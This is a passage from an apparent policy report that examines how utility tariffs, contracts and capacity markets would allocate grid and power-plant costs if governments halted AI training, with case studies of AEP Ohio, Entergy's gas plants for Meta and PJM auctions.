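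A data center can honor its whole contract and still leave part of the utility's investment unrecovered. Kelly-Detwiler notes in *The Promise, Uncertainty and Unparalleled Risk of Data Center Load* that recent contracts often run for 12 to 15 years after a ramp-up period of four or five, while the equipment can last more than 30 or 40. If $300 million of grid equipment has a 40-year life and the customer leaves after 20, half of the cost is still in the rate base. A departing data center's share of the loss depends mainly on the minimum payments and exit fees in its contract.

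## How far large-load tariffs secure the cost

A large-load tariff would protect a utility's other customers fairly well during a short or medium training halt, as long as the data center's owner could keep paying. It would protect them less well in the long run, because most contracts under these tariffs end long before customers have finished paying for the equipment.

Regulators want such terms partly because developers know far more about their own projects than regulators do. *Building Resilient Foundations for Large Loads* (Eberle and Kadoch, 2026) argues that customers with money at stake are less likely to ask for power they won't use.

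### What each term does

AEP Ohio, which serves Columbus and other parts of Ohio, has one of the most detailed tariffs. The state regulator ordered it in July 2025 (PUCO, 2025). It applies to new data centers and expansions of 25 MW or more. AEP Ohio owns lines and substations but no power plants, so its tariff secures only the cost of delivering electricity.

If a customer stays but uses less, the main protection is the minimum demand charge. A demand charge depends on the customer's highest draw in a month, not its total energy use. According to the law firm Vorys, AEP Ohio's minimum for a large data center is 85% of contracted capacity, up from 65% under its earlier terms.

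At an illustrative rate of $8 per kW a month, a 600 MW data center would pay $57.6 million a year for delivery at full load. If a halt cut its draw to 300 MW, it would owe $28.8 million a year without a minimum charge and about $49 million with one.

The contract lasts for a ramp-up period of up to four years, plus eight more. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* sets the contract capacity at no less than 50% of the final amount in the first year, 65% in the second, 80% in the third and 90% in the fourth. If a customer stopped adding chips in the first year, its minimum would still rise from 255 MW to 510 MW by the fifth.

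A customer that leaves during those first 12 years still owes the minimum charges. Once five years have passed since the ramp-up, it can leave by paying an exit fee equal to 36 months of minimum charges, or about $147 million in the example. Three years of the initial term remain at that point, so leaving then costs as much as staying connected and using no power.

The customer can also ask AEP Ohio to transfer up to a quarter of its capacity to another customer. The new customer must sign up under the same tariff, which covers only data centers, and is not allowed to pay the original customer for the capacity. A transfer of 150 MW would save the customer in the example about $12 million a year. During a halt, few other data centers would want the capacity, and a factory that wanted it could not get it through a transfer.

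Before a site opens, a separate agreement requires the customer to repay all buildout costs if it cancels the project or delays it by more than 12 months. A six-month halt would not trigger that payment, but a two-year halt could.

If the customer goes bankrupt, collateral is the only money the utility can count on. AEP Ohio requires collateral equal to half the minimum charges for the whole term, or about $266 million in the example. If the customer failed after three years, it would still owe about $436 million, so the collateral would leave about $170 million uncovered.

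A company doesn't have to post collateral if it has a credit rating of at least A- from S&P and A3 from Moody's, and cash of more than ten times the collateral requirement. Amazon and Microsoft would easily qualify for this exemption, while heavily indebted cloud companies would not. The exemption makes sense for a short halt, but a company that is financially strong when it signs could be much weaker several years into a long one.

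### How AEP Ohio's queue shrank

AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data center projects in central Ohio in 2023 because it was running short of transmission capacity. By the time the tariff took effect, developers had asked for more than 30 GW. When AEP Ohio reopened the queue under the new terms, requests fell to about 13 GW.

To stay in the queue, a developer had to control its site and pay for a study costing $10,000 to $100,000. A developer with a serious plan for a billion-dollar campus wouldn't abandon it over a $100,000 fee, so much of the 17 GW that dropped out was probably speculative or duplicated elsewhere. Some developers may also have been unwilling to accept the 12-year commitment or decided to build their own gas plants.

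The smaller queue protects customers before anyone signs a contract. If AEP Ohio had planned lines for 30 GW and a halt had then begun, regulators would have had to decide who should pay for equipment that was never needed.

### How other states' terms compare

Utilities in roughly 30 states had adopted or proposed large-load tariffs by late 2025, and more states were adopting them in September 2026 (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). The table compares AEP Ohio's terms with the rules in three other states.

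| | AEP Ohio | Dominion, Virginia | Georgia Power | Texas Senate Bill 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | New data centers of 25 MW or more | Customers of 25 MW or more with steady demand | New customers above 100 MW | Customers of 75 MW or more |
| Minimum payment | Up to 85% of contracted delivery capacity | 85% for delivery, 60% for generation | Set in each contract | None |
| Contract length | Up to 12 years | 14 years | Set in each contract | None |
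| Ramp-up | Up to 4 of the 12 years | Up to 4 of the 14 years | Set in each contract | None |
| Collateral | Half of all minimum charges, unless the customer is financially strong | Required | Set in each contract | $50,000 per MW in a 2025 draft rule |
| Secures power plants | No | Partly | Depends on the contract | No |

Dominion's terms, which take effect in January 2027, set a lower minimum for generation than for delivery. That is reasonable in normal times, because a utility can sell spare electricity more easily than it can move a substation. But in a halt, Dominion might have to sell that electricity when other utilities and generators also had spare power.

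Georgia's regulators let Georgia Power write special terms for large customers, and they review the contracts, so the protection varies from one data center to the next. In December 2025 the regulators approved about 10 GW of new supply, mostly to serve data centers. Georgia Power promised that large customers' payments would reduce a typical household's bill by at least $8.50 a month, but that reduction depends on those customers arriving and continuing to pay.

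The Texas security deposit would be only $30 million for a 600 MW site. It discourages speculation but would not cover a large grid upgrade. Texas needs less protection for power plants because merchant generators own most of them.

Utilities don't always want strict terms. Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, names the utility profit model as one complication. Tough terms could send large customers, and the profitable investment they bring, to another state.

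### Entergy's gas plants for Meta

One data center in Louisiana could end up with ten new gas plants. The contract that is supposed to pay for them is private, and the state's regulator has not approved it.

In October 2024, Entergy Louisiana applied to build three 754 MW plants, totaling 2,262 MW, for Meta's Hyperion data center in Richland Parish, in the state's rural northeast. Entergy originally expected the plants to cost $3.2 billion. The Louisiana Public Service Commission approved them by four votes to one in August 2025 (Tomich, 2025, *Louisiana bets big on Meta, approving major gas power expansion*).

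Meta's side committed to buying power for 15 years, with up to three five-year extensions. If Entergy wrote off the three plants evenly over 30 years, $1.6 billion of their cost would remain when the first term ended.

That gap helps explain why the two sides describe the deal differently. Lane Sisung, a consultant to the commission, said Meta was covering 100% of the cost of the three turbines, according to News From The States. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Entergy Doesn’t Want Louisianans to Know* says Meta would pay for a "substantial portion" of the plants only if it signed up for another 15 years. Entergy designed the minimum monthly charges to cover each year's costs during the contract, so Meta could pay everything it owed for 15 years and still leave half of the construction cost for others to pay.

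Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025) sets out the terms the commission approved. The plants count as resources for all of Entergy's customers, and Entergy may recover what it prudently spends on building them. The settlement explicitly does not approve the contract with Meta's subsidiary. If that contract failed, other customers could therefore still have to pay for the plants, although the commission could penalize Entergy for managing the contract badly.

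The protections include a fee for early termination, a guaranty from the customer's parent company and credit insurance. If the customer left, Entergy would have to get as much value as it could from the spare capacity and ask the commission how to use the fee. The amounts are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the plants' cost they would cover. The customer pays directly for the substations and short lines that serve only the data center, but Entergy can include the cost of a 60-mile transmission line in everyone's rates.

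Commissioner Foster Campbell, whose district includes the site, called the project a "once-in-a-generation investment opportunity", according to 10/12 Industry Report's *Entergy wins approval to power Meta’s planned $10B data center*. Entergy estimated the effect on bills at about $1 a month. The commission's staff, Walmart and the Sierra Club, which often opposes gas plants, also supported the settlement.

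A better argument for the plants, made in the settlement, is that Entergy already expected to need two combined-cycle plants and two smaller turbines between 2041 and 2044, about when its first contract with Meta would end. If Meta left then, the three plants built for it could meet that need. That would be little help if a halt emptied the data center in 2029.

S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025) reports that environmental, consumer and industrial groups objected. The Alliance for Affordable Energy, a consumer group, and the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the contract was too short, that construction could go over budget, and that Entergy and its customer could change the contract without the commission's approval.

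Meta then changed the ownership of the data center. Earthjustice's *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC* (2026), filed for those two groups, describes how funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80% of the project through a company called Beignet. Beignet borrowed $27 billion and took over Laidley, the subsidiary that had signed the electricity contract. Meta kept 20% and rents the data center on four-year leases, so it could leave as early as 2033. If it left and a sale of the site did not repay the investors, Meta would cover the difference.

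The groups argued that Beignet has no assets apart from the data center, and that Meta's guaranty to Entergy comes from a company that no longer owns the customer. The guaranty may still have value, since a guaranty normally binds whoever signed it, but its wording is confidential. The groups' claim that a 15-year commitment has shrunk to four years is weaker, because Laidley still owes 15 years of payments, although it might struggle to make them without Meta's rent.

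The groups also wanted the commission to find out whether Entergy had known about the new arrangement before the vote. They pointed to South Carolina, where regulators barred the utility behind the abandoned V.C. Summer reactors from recovering $1.96 billion because it had withheld information. In February 2026 the Louisiana commission declined to investigate, according to Earthjustice's *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe*.

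A month later, Meta and Entergy announced seven more plants. Together, the ten plants would have a capacity of about 7.5 GW and increase the capacity of Louisiana's grid by more than 30%, according to Fortune (2026). The seven new plants would cost $12.9 billion, according to S&P Global. That is about $2,440 per kW, 73% more than the original estimate for the first three. *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that one of those three is also over budget.

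Entergy says Meta will pay its full cost of service and that the two agreements will save other customers about $2.65 billion. Those savings presumably depend on Meta continuing to pay. IEEFA's *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026) warns that Entergy's customers would be liable for stranded costs if demand for AI fell short. Its author, Cathy Kunkel, testified against the first three plants, but the settlement's terms support her warning. Entergy's need for new plants in the 2040s also protects customers much less with ten plants than with three.

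*Meta hides data center info as it pushes more risks* (Arbaje, 2026) reports that a judge ruled that Meta had to provide more information about the expansion, but that the commission canceled the subpoena in August. The commission is due to vote on the seven plants on December 16. Opponents have asked a judge to stop the vote, arguing that the commission adopted its fast-track process without telling the public, according to a December 2 report, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* (Hawkins, 2026).

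The loss would depend heavily on when a halt began. If it began before the commission approved the seven plants, the commission could postpone them, and the loss would be limited to what Entergy had already committed. If it began a few years later, customers could have to pay for several half-built plants.

### What a 15-year contract leaves unpaid

Suppose a utility builds a 600 MW plant for one data center at $2,500 per kW, or $1.5 billion. It writes off the cost evenly over 40 years, at $37.5 million a year, and the data center signs a 15-year contract to pay that amount each year. A halt begins in year 3. The table shows how much of the construction cost the utility would still have to recover from later sales or other customers.

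| What the data center does | Cost still to recover |
|---|---|
| Pays in full until year 15 | $937.5 million |
| Stops using power at the end of year 3 and pays a 60% minimum until year 15 | $1.12 billion |
| Defaults at the end of year 3, leaving $150 million of collateral | $1.24 billion |
| Defaults at the end of year 3, leaving no collateral | $1.39 billion |

If the customer pays in full, the length of the halt does not directly change the result. Even a ten-year halt would end before the contract did. The $937.5 million would be at risk without a halt too, and the utility's main worry would be whether anyone wanted the power after year 15.

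The example omits the return to the utility's investors, including interest on its debt. At the 8% used earlier, customers would owe about $99 million in the first year on an unrecovered $1.24 billion. It also omits revenue from reselling the power or the plant. At the price per megawatt that Talen agreed to pay for two modern gas plants in 2025, a 600 MW plant would sell for about $790 million. That would reduce the loss after a default to about $450 million, though the price would probably be lower in a halt.

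A utility could avoid most of this problem by writing off the plant over the 15 years of the contract. The data center would pay $100 million a year instead of $37.5 million, and no cost would be left to recover when the contract ended. If the plant ran at 90% of its capacity, the extra $62.5 million would add about $13 per MWh to the price of its power, which many AI companies could afford. The faster write-off would help less if the customer defaulted early. After a default at three years, $1.05 billion would remain unrecovered once the utility had used the same $150 million of collateral.

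### The pledges and federal measures of 2026

In March 2026 President Trump demanded that technology companies pledge to pay for their own electricity, according to EnergyNow (2026). Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge that month. They promised to pay for the new power supplies and grid upgrades their data centers need, whether or not they use the electricity.

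That pledge would cover a training halt, but it is voluntary and there is no penalty for breaking it. An opponent of Entergy's plans quoted by Earthjustice said the Louisiana commission would ultimately have to enforce it. The commission could do that only by writing the pledge into a tariff or an order. State regulators could also require the same payments without a pledge.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta resisted binding terms in Ohio less than a year before they signed a voluntary pledge, which is a reason for caution. They opposed the AEP Ohio settlement and proposed an alternative that would have shifted more costs to households, according to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026). The Consumers' Counsel helped negotiate the settlement, so it isn't a neutral judge of the alternative.

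In September the House of Representatives passed a bill that would make state regulators consider requiring data centers to pay for the electricity they use, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). Congress has used this approach since a 1978 energy law, which requires states to hold a proceeding on certain standards but lets them reject those standards. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners told Howland that the bill would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing, and they did not expect the Senate to pass it before the midterms. The bill will expire if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January.

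FERC's June orders to grid operators could have more force, because companies must follow a transmission tariff once FERC approves it and can face heavy fines for breaking its rules. But those tariffs would secure the cost of transmission, not of power plants that a state regulator has approved. For a case like Entergy's, the enforceable protections are the state's orders, the customer's contract and the guaranty behind it.

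### Would a government-ordered halt excuse the customer?

None of the terms in the comparison table mentions a government order to stop training AI. The closest is AEP Ohio's rule that customers owe minimum charges even after "choosing to curtail, reduce, suspend or terminate service". That clearly covers a company that halts training voluntarily, but a company under a government order could argue that it had no choice.

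As with power purchase agreements, that argument would be weak if only training were banned and stronger if the data center were ordered to close.

Unlike an ordinary contract, a tariff has terms approved by a regulator, so the utility can't quietly excuse a favored customer. But the regulator can change those terms. AEP Ohio warns that older data centers, now exempt from its tariff, could lose that exemption in a pending rate case. In a long halt, AI companies would probably ask regulators for lower minimum charges, while consumer groups would ask for more collateral.

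Regulators could state in advance that minimum charges continue when a government restricts how a customer uses its electricity. They could also decide whether a delay caused by a halt counts toward deadlines such as AEP Ohio's 12-month limit. Without a rule on such delays, a developer that obeyed a two-year halt might have to repay the full cost of a grid connection it still intended to use.

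## Selling the power to others or paying for it to stand ready

Other customers would probably buy most of the electricity freed up by a training halt, but for less than AI companies agreed to pay. Much of the United States is short of power plants, so lower demand from AI would first shrink that shortage. The power would be hardest to sell during a long halt or in places with few other large customers.

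### Who else would buy it

The most eager buyers are data center operators still waiting for power. PJM expects data center demand in its region to grow by as much as 70 GW by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). Many of the operators' projects are also for AI, and a halt would remove some of them. Those that run existing models or ordinary cloud services would remain and could connect sooner.

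Outside data centers, the biggest need for new generating capacity is to replace old power plants. McKinsey's *Powering AI* estimates that 50 to 75 GW of coal and other aging plants could retire in the United States by 2030. A gas plant built for an AI company could replace one of them if both are on the same part of the grid.

Ordinary demand grows much more slowly. McKinsey expects data centers to account for about 75% of the growth in US power demand over the next decade. In PJM, the forecast peak for the year starting in June 2027 was 5,250 MW higher than the year before, and data centers accounted for 5,100 MW of the increase, according to Calpine Solutions' *PJM’s 2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Clears at the FERC-Approved Price Cap* (2025).

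Electric cars won't fill the gap soon. Americans bought about 1.3 million of them in 2025. If each uses 3.6 MWh a year, they draw about 0.5 GW in total on average. Electric heating adds more demand on cold nights, but many new heat pumps replace older electric heaters that used more power.

One aluminum smelter planned in Oklahoma would use about 1.2 GW around the clock to make 750,000 metric tons a year. But American aluminum producers say a new smelter needs power at about $40 per MWh, half what Amazon is paying Talen.

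### How far short PJM is

PJM runs a capacity market, an auction that pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. It forecasts the peak for a future year, adds a reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather, and buys enough capacity to cover both. The table shows selected results from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

| Year starting in June | Price per MW per day | Reserve margin bought | Target |
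|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $164.77 | 19.8% | 16.1% |
| 2024 | $28.92 | 20.4% | 17.7% |
| 2025 | $269.92 | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 2026 | $329.17 (cap) | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| 2027 | $333.44 (cap) | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028 | $325.00 (cap) | 14.7% | 20.0% |

The price rose ninefold between the 2024 and 2025 auction years, while the reserve margin fell by only two percentage points. PJM changed how it credits plants between those auctions, so the margins aren't strictly comparable, but the jump shows how sensitive the price is to the margin when supply is tight. PJM estimates that the latest price would have been about $555 without the cap.

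The latest auction left PJM 6,831 MW short of its requirement. That requirement is the forecast peak multiplied by 0.9401, which is below 1 because PJM credits each plant only with the output it expects in an emergency. The forecast peak would therefore have to fall by about 7.3 GW to end the shortage. A halt starting now could remove 4 to 5 GW from OpenAI and Anthropic together, and only some of their sites are in PJM. The 7.3 GW is also more than all the growth PJM added to its forecasts for the last two auctions.

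But PJM's projected shortage can disappear much faster than companies can build plants. PJM had planned to buy 6,800 MW of extra capacity to cover it. After utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers, it might need as little as 630 MW, according to Jefferies analysts cited in Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). If the lower figure is right, a halt that removed even 1 GW of demand from PJM would leave it with a small surplus.

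Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) think PJM's shortage is partly a mistake. In *Full of Cold Air*, they estimate that errors in PJM's reserve model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells access to its own version of the model, so it profits from doubts about PJM's. Still, the recent cut in forecasts shows that the 6.8 GW figure is imprecise.

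### How a market absorbs a surplus

Energy prices would fall within days of a large drop in demand. Grid operators run the cheapest plants first, and the most expensive plant they need sets the price for all of them. If that plant costs $50 per MWh to run and is no longer needed, one that costs $35 might set the price instead. Every generator selling at the market price would then earn $15 less per MWh.

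Capacity prices take longer to fall, because PJM has already bought capacity through May 2029. A two-year halt that began now would end before then. P3 (2026), a trade group of power producers, points out that PJM can sell back some of its purchases in smaller, later auctions if demand falls short. But customers would recover only part of what they had paid. If PJM bought 1,000 MW at $325 per MW-day and sold it back at $50, customers would lose about $100 million over the year.

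The next main auction, for the year starting in June 2029, is due this month. Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, reports that state ratepayer advocates and PJM's market monitor want PJM to postpone it until planned data centers are out of the forecast. They argue that going ahead could needlessly cost customers billions of dollars. A halt would strengthen their argument if it began before the auction, but after the auction PJM would already have bought the capacity.

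A price floor would also limit the savings. The auction has a cap of $337.83 and a floor of $181.91, according to PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026), so even a large surplus could lower the price by only 46% from the cap. The floor gives investors some protection from a fall in demand, at customers' expense.

If prices stayed low, owners would close the plants that cost most to keep running, mainly old coal and gas plants. The closures would eliminate the surplus, and prices would begin to recover. Fewer companies would also start new plants. New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) finds that uncertainty about data centers is already discouraging investment. In the latest auction, new plants and upgrades supplied only 525 MW despite the high price. Even the possibility of a halt could therefore prolong the current shortage.

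### A regional example

Suppose a region has 23,000 MW of power plants and a peak demand of 20,000 MW. Its reserve margin is 15%. To reach a target of 20%, it would need 24,000 MW, so it is 1,000 MW short.

Over the next two years, companies finish 2,000 MW of new plants and close 1,000 MW of old ones. Without a halt, data centers add 3,000 MW of demand and other customers add 200 MW. The table shows four possible results.

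| Change in data center demand | Peak | Plants | Reserve margin | Against the 20% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt, 3,000 MW of growth | 23,200 MW | 24,000 MW | 3% | 3,840 MW short |
| Halt removes two-thirds of the growth | 21,200 MW | 24,000 MW | 13% | 1,440 MW short |
| Halt removes all the growth | 20,200 MW | 24,000 MW | 19% | 240 MW short |
| Halt removes all the growth and 1,000 MW of existing load | 19,200 MW | 24,000 MW | 25% | 960 MW too much |

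The region has a surplus only in the last case. If other customers keep adding 100 MW of demand a year, the region needs another 120 MW of plants each year, including reserves, and the surplus lasts eight years. If their demand grows only 0.1% a year, about the rate PJM's forecast implies, the surplus lasts 40 years.

Closing one large coal plant would remove the same surplus at once, so retirements matter much more than electric cars or new factories in a region like PJM. If the owners of the old plants had canceled the 1,000 MW of closures, the surplus would have doubled to 1,960 MW.

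### Shortage or overbuilding

McKinsey thinks US power companies are more likely to build too little than too much. It counts about 40 GW of spare capacity and 100 GW of new plants on the way. It expects 50 to 75 GW of retirements and about 120 GW of new demand by 2030, which leaves a shortfall of 30 to 55 GW. According to Wilden, the Bank of America analysts put the shortfall at more than 100 GW and expect companies to rely more on on-site gas plants and batteries as a result.

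The opposing case rests on the poor record of demand forecasts. *Risk of AI-driven, overbuilt infrastructure is real* (Kunkel and Wamsted, 2025) reports that within 18 months Georgia Power dropped 44% of the data center growth in its 2023 forecast. Vistra's chief executive told investors that connection queues might overstate demand three- to fivefold. The consulting firm London Economics calculated in 2025 that the demand in US grid forecasts would require about 90% of the world's supply of new AI chips, although American buyers took less than half.

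Amory Lovins, a physicist who co-founded the clean-energy group RMI, warned in 2025 that power companies could again build for demand that never comes. Around 2000, some analysts predicted that computers and the internet would soon use half of America's electricity. In the mid-2010s, data centers used about 2%, largely because the equipment had become much more efficient.

Nearly everyone making these forecasts has an interest in them. McKinsey advises power companies, and Bank of America's clients include companies that need money to build. R Street's *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts* notes that utilities in competitive states have used PJM's high auction prices to argue that they should own power plants again. On the other side, Vistra and Constellation own existing plants, which are worth more if competitors don't build. IEEFA wants the country to move away from fossil fuels, and London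 Economics wrote its report for an environmental law group that opposes new gas plants.

The two sides mainly disagree about how much demand will remain once duplicate requests are removed from the queues. They disagree less about the queues themselves. McKinsey finds that connection requests are nine times as large as the demand it expects by 2030, and reports that AEP Ohio's queue has shrunk further, to 5.64 GW. Kunkel and Wamsted also argued in June 2025 that the AI boom was slowing, but they were wrong about that, as data center spending has surged since then.

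On McKinsey's figures, a halt would have to remove between a quarter and nearly half of the expected growth in data center demand before the country had a surplus. If the critics are right, a surplus is coming anyway, and a halt would make it larger and earlier. A shortage seems more likely through about 2029, because companies can't get turbines fast enough to build many extra plants by then. Overbuilding is a greater risk for plants due in the 2030s, when forecasts are least reliable. A two-year halt would therefore mostly relieve a shortage, while a ten-year halt could leave many new plants without enough customers.

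### Limits of place and price

Electricity can reach another buyer only if the lines to that buyer have room. The United States has three main grids, and the links between them are small, so spare power in West Texas can't replace a coal plant in Ohio. Even inside PJM, the area around Chicago and Dominion's territory in Virginia can't import enough power for some emergencies. Chicago's import limit has fallen by 68% in a year, partly because of data centers. PJM estimates that without a price cap, capacity in its latest auction would have cost $777 per MW per day near Chicago and $555 elsewhere.

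A halt that emptied data centers around Chicago or in Virginia would free power where other customers badly need it. Spare capacity at Meta's site in rural Louisiana would be harder to use. Entergy's transmission lines could carry some of the 7.5 GW from the site's ten gas plants to other customers, but that is a lot of power for one state to absorb.

Price also limits these sales. A gas plant that spends $25 per MWh on fuel can sell to a smelter at $40 and have $15 left over. But if the plant needs $50 per MWh to repay its construction cost, its owner would still lose $35 on every MWh sold. An existing plant with little debt could accept that price more easily. A halt could therefore prevent investors in new plants from recovering much of their money, even if every plant kept running and sold its power.

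### Sites that have changed hands

Large grid connections have often outlasted their first owner's business. Alcoa stopped making aluminum at Rockdale, Texas, in 2008. A bitcoin mine later opened on land beside the smelter, and its owner, Riot Platforms, agreed in January 2026 to lease part of the site's capacity to the chip company AMD for a data center. Century Aluminum idled its smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, in 2022 because electricity had become too expensive. In early 2026 it sold the site, with 480 MW of power available, to the data center developer TeraWulf for about $200 million and a small stake in the project.

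Bitcoin mines can be converted even faster, because they already have the substations that a data center needs. In December 2022, after a crash in cryptocurrency prices, Galaxy Digital bought the Helios mine in West Texas for $65 million. It has since leased 800 MW there to CoreWeave for AI. The new owner still has to add much better cooling, backup power and network connections, because a bitcoin mine can tolerate interruptions that an AI data center can't.

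Data center sites with power sold well because AI companies badly needed it. In a training halt, the owner of a 1 GW site would be looking for a buyer when AI companies needed fewer sites. The best buyer would probably be a large cloud company that still needed capacity for inference. Such a company could buy the finished site and leave one of its own unfinished.

Few factories need a whole gigawatt. The owner could divide the site among several smaller users, but this would require new substations, and finding enough users could take years. Bitcoin miners could move in quickly if power were cheap enough. They would also be easy to remove when training resumed, which would suit an owner who expected a halt of medium length. In a long halt, the owner might have to sell the site for a price like the one Galaxy paid for Helios.

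### Who pays for spare capacity

Customers or taxpayers may pay a power plant's owner to keep it available even when no one needs its electricity. The table compares four ways of doing this by their approximate payments per kW of capacity.

| Arrangement | Example | Cost per kW a year | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity market | PJM, from June 2028 | $119 | Customers across PJM |
| Reliability contract | Brandon Shores coal plant, Maryland | $114 | Customers in and around Maryland |
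| Government reserve | Germany's capacity reserve, 2024–2026 | €100 | German grid users |
| Federal emergency order | J.H. Campbell coal plant, Michigan | $157 at its 2025 pace | Customers in much of the Midwest |

The figures aren't exactly comparable, because some plants also earn money by selling electricity. But all four arrangements cost more than ten times as much as mothballing a gas plant. A mothballed plant takes months to restart, while plants in these arrangements have to keep enough staff and fuel to respond quickly.

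A capacity market pays any qualifying plant, old or new, and the price falls when there are too many plants. At the 2024 auction price, a plant would receive only about $11 per kW a year, too little to keep many unneeded plants open. Texas has no capacity market, so a generator there earns money by selling electricity, sometimes at extremely high prices during a shortage, and has to cover its own costs in years with few shortages.

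Grid operators use reliability contracts when closing a plant would endanger the local network. Brandon Shores, for example, is staying open under one until transmission companies finish the lines that will replace it. During a halt, such a contract would be useful only if the local network needed the plant, and it would end when the new lines opened.

Germany's capacity reserve pays plants to stay out of the market and start within about 12 hours in an emergency. The plants can't return to the market afterward, which prevents the reserve from undercutting other generators. Germany also paid the owners of several lignite plants about €1.6 billion to hold them in standby before closing them. It brought five of those units back in October 2022, after Russia had cut off most of its gas. A reserve meant to keep plants ready for the end of a training halt would instead have to let them return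 to supplying ordinary customers or AI companies.

Emergency orders are the least predictable of the four. In May 2025 the US energy secretary ordered the Campbell plant to stay open eight days before its planned closing date, and later renewed the order. Keeping the plant open had cost about $80 million by the end of September. Such orders make it harder to resell power built for AI, because every old plant that stays open leaves less room for a new one. A halt would also weaken the claim that there is an emergency.

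PJM's planned purchase of extra capacity, the reliability backstop, would add another form of payment. PJM's board decided to act because it doubted that a voluntary scheme would buy enough capacity, according to PJM (2026). FERC approved only part of the plan in September because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM delayed the purchase, as Howland (2026) reports in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*.

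PJM's Independent Market Monitor (2026) proposed a stricter division of the cost. Data centers that were not online by June 1, 2026 would stay out of the next main auctions. Their owners would have to buy capacity through the backstop, arrange new plants of their own, or accept that PJM could cut their power during a shortage. If a halt made that capacity unnecessary, the owners, rather than households, would pay most of the bill. The owners' credit would matter as much as it does under a large-load tariff.

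### Who gains and who loses from lower prices

Customers in competitive markets would gain most. Howland's *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (2026) reports that wholesale power costs in PJM rose 46% to $56.7 billion in the part of 2026 it covers. PJM's market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of the latest capacity auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centers, according to Howland's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). A training halt would save less than that, because most existing data centers would stay open.

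If a halt had lowered the latest auction price from the cap to the floor of $175, the same capacity would have cost $8.8 billion, a saving of $7.6 billion. That is about $115 for each of the region's 66 million residents, though part of it would go to businesses. The real saving would be smaller because some utilities own their plants or have bought power under contracts at other prices.

Merchant generators would lose what those customers gained. *The AI Boom Has a Power Problem* (South, 2026) reports that Talen's capacity revenue has nearly tripled, but that the company has about $9.5 billion in debt and has fixed the price of only 30% of its 2028 output. Talen's contract with Amazon would protect part of its income, but the rest would fall with market prices. Owners of old coal plants would fare worse, because many of those plants are profitable only when prices are high.

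AI companies with long-term contracts would lose too, because the gap between their contract price and the market price would widen. Gas producers would sell less fuel.

Customers of regulated utilities might not gain. Their utility would spend less on fuel, but it could still charge them for plants and lines built for data centers. The same halt could therefore lower a household's bill in Ohio, where merchant companies own most power plants, and raise a household's bill in Louisiana.

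## How much power would be ready when training resumed

After a halt of six months or two years, AI companies would probably have more power available for training than when they stopped. How much more would depend mostly on how much inference had grown during the halt. After a ten-year halt they could have less, because other customers might have taken over many of the sites.

### The account

An estimate of the power ready for AI at the end of a halt needs four inputs:

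ready power = energized capacity at the start + projects completed during the halt − capacity sold to others − capacity lost through disuse

Owners lose capacity through disuse when they give up a grid connection, let a power plant decay or strip a substation for parts. Inference and other permitted work would go on using part of the ready power, and the rest would be free for training:

power free for training = ready power − power used by inference and other permitted work

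Suppose every country with a leading AI company joins a halt in January 2027. AI data centers worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity at the start of 2026, according to *Compute Forecast*, part of Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe and AI. Adding a guess of 10 GW for 2026 brings the total to 40 GW. The guess falls between the 5 GW that Sightline Climate found under construction in February and the 16 GW due for the year. Europe 2031 puts current growth at 2.2-fold a year, which would give 66 GW, but that would require more than twice the new capacity due in 2026.

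Training and research probably use about 30% of the 40 GW, or 12 GW. The leading developers devote roughly half of their compute to this work, but they have less than half of the world's AI compute.

In a strict halt, governments hold inference and other permitted work at the remaining 28 GW, so the freed chips sit idle. In a permissive halt, that work grows to 34 GW after six months and 60 GW after two years. It then grows by 10% a year, reaching about 130 GW ten years into the halt.

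Most sites due to open in the first six months are nearly finished, so the strict and permissive versions both add 8 GW. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports an IEA count of roughly 50 GW planned at 93 large AI sites, which is a useful upper limit for the two-year halt. Companies finish about 25 GW of that in the strict version and 35 GW in the permissive one. The remaining inputs are judgments, and the results are scenarios, not forecasts.

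| GW | Six months, strict | Six months, permissive | Two years, strict | Two years, permissive | Ten years, strict | Ten years, permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energized at the start | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Completed | +8 | +8 | +25 | +35 | +30 | +120 |
| Sold to others | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 | −25 | −10 |
| Lost through disuse | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| **Ready for AI** | 48 | 48 | 59 | 75 | 35 | 145 |
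| Inference and other permitted work | −28 | −34 | −28 | −60 | −28 | −130 |
| **Free for training** | 20 | 14 | 31 | 15 | 7 | 15 |

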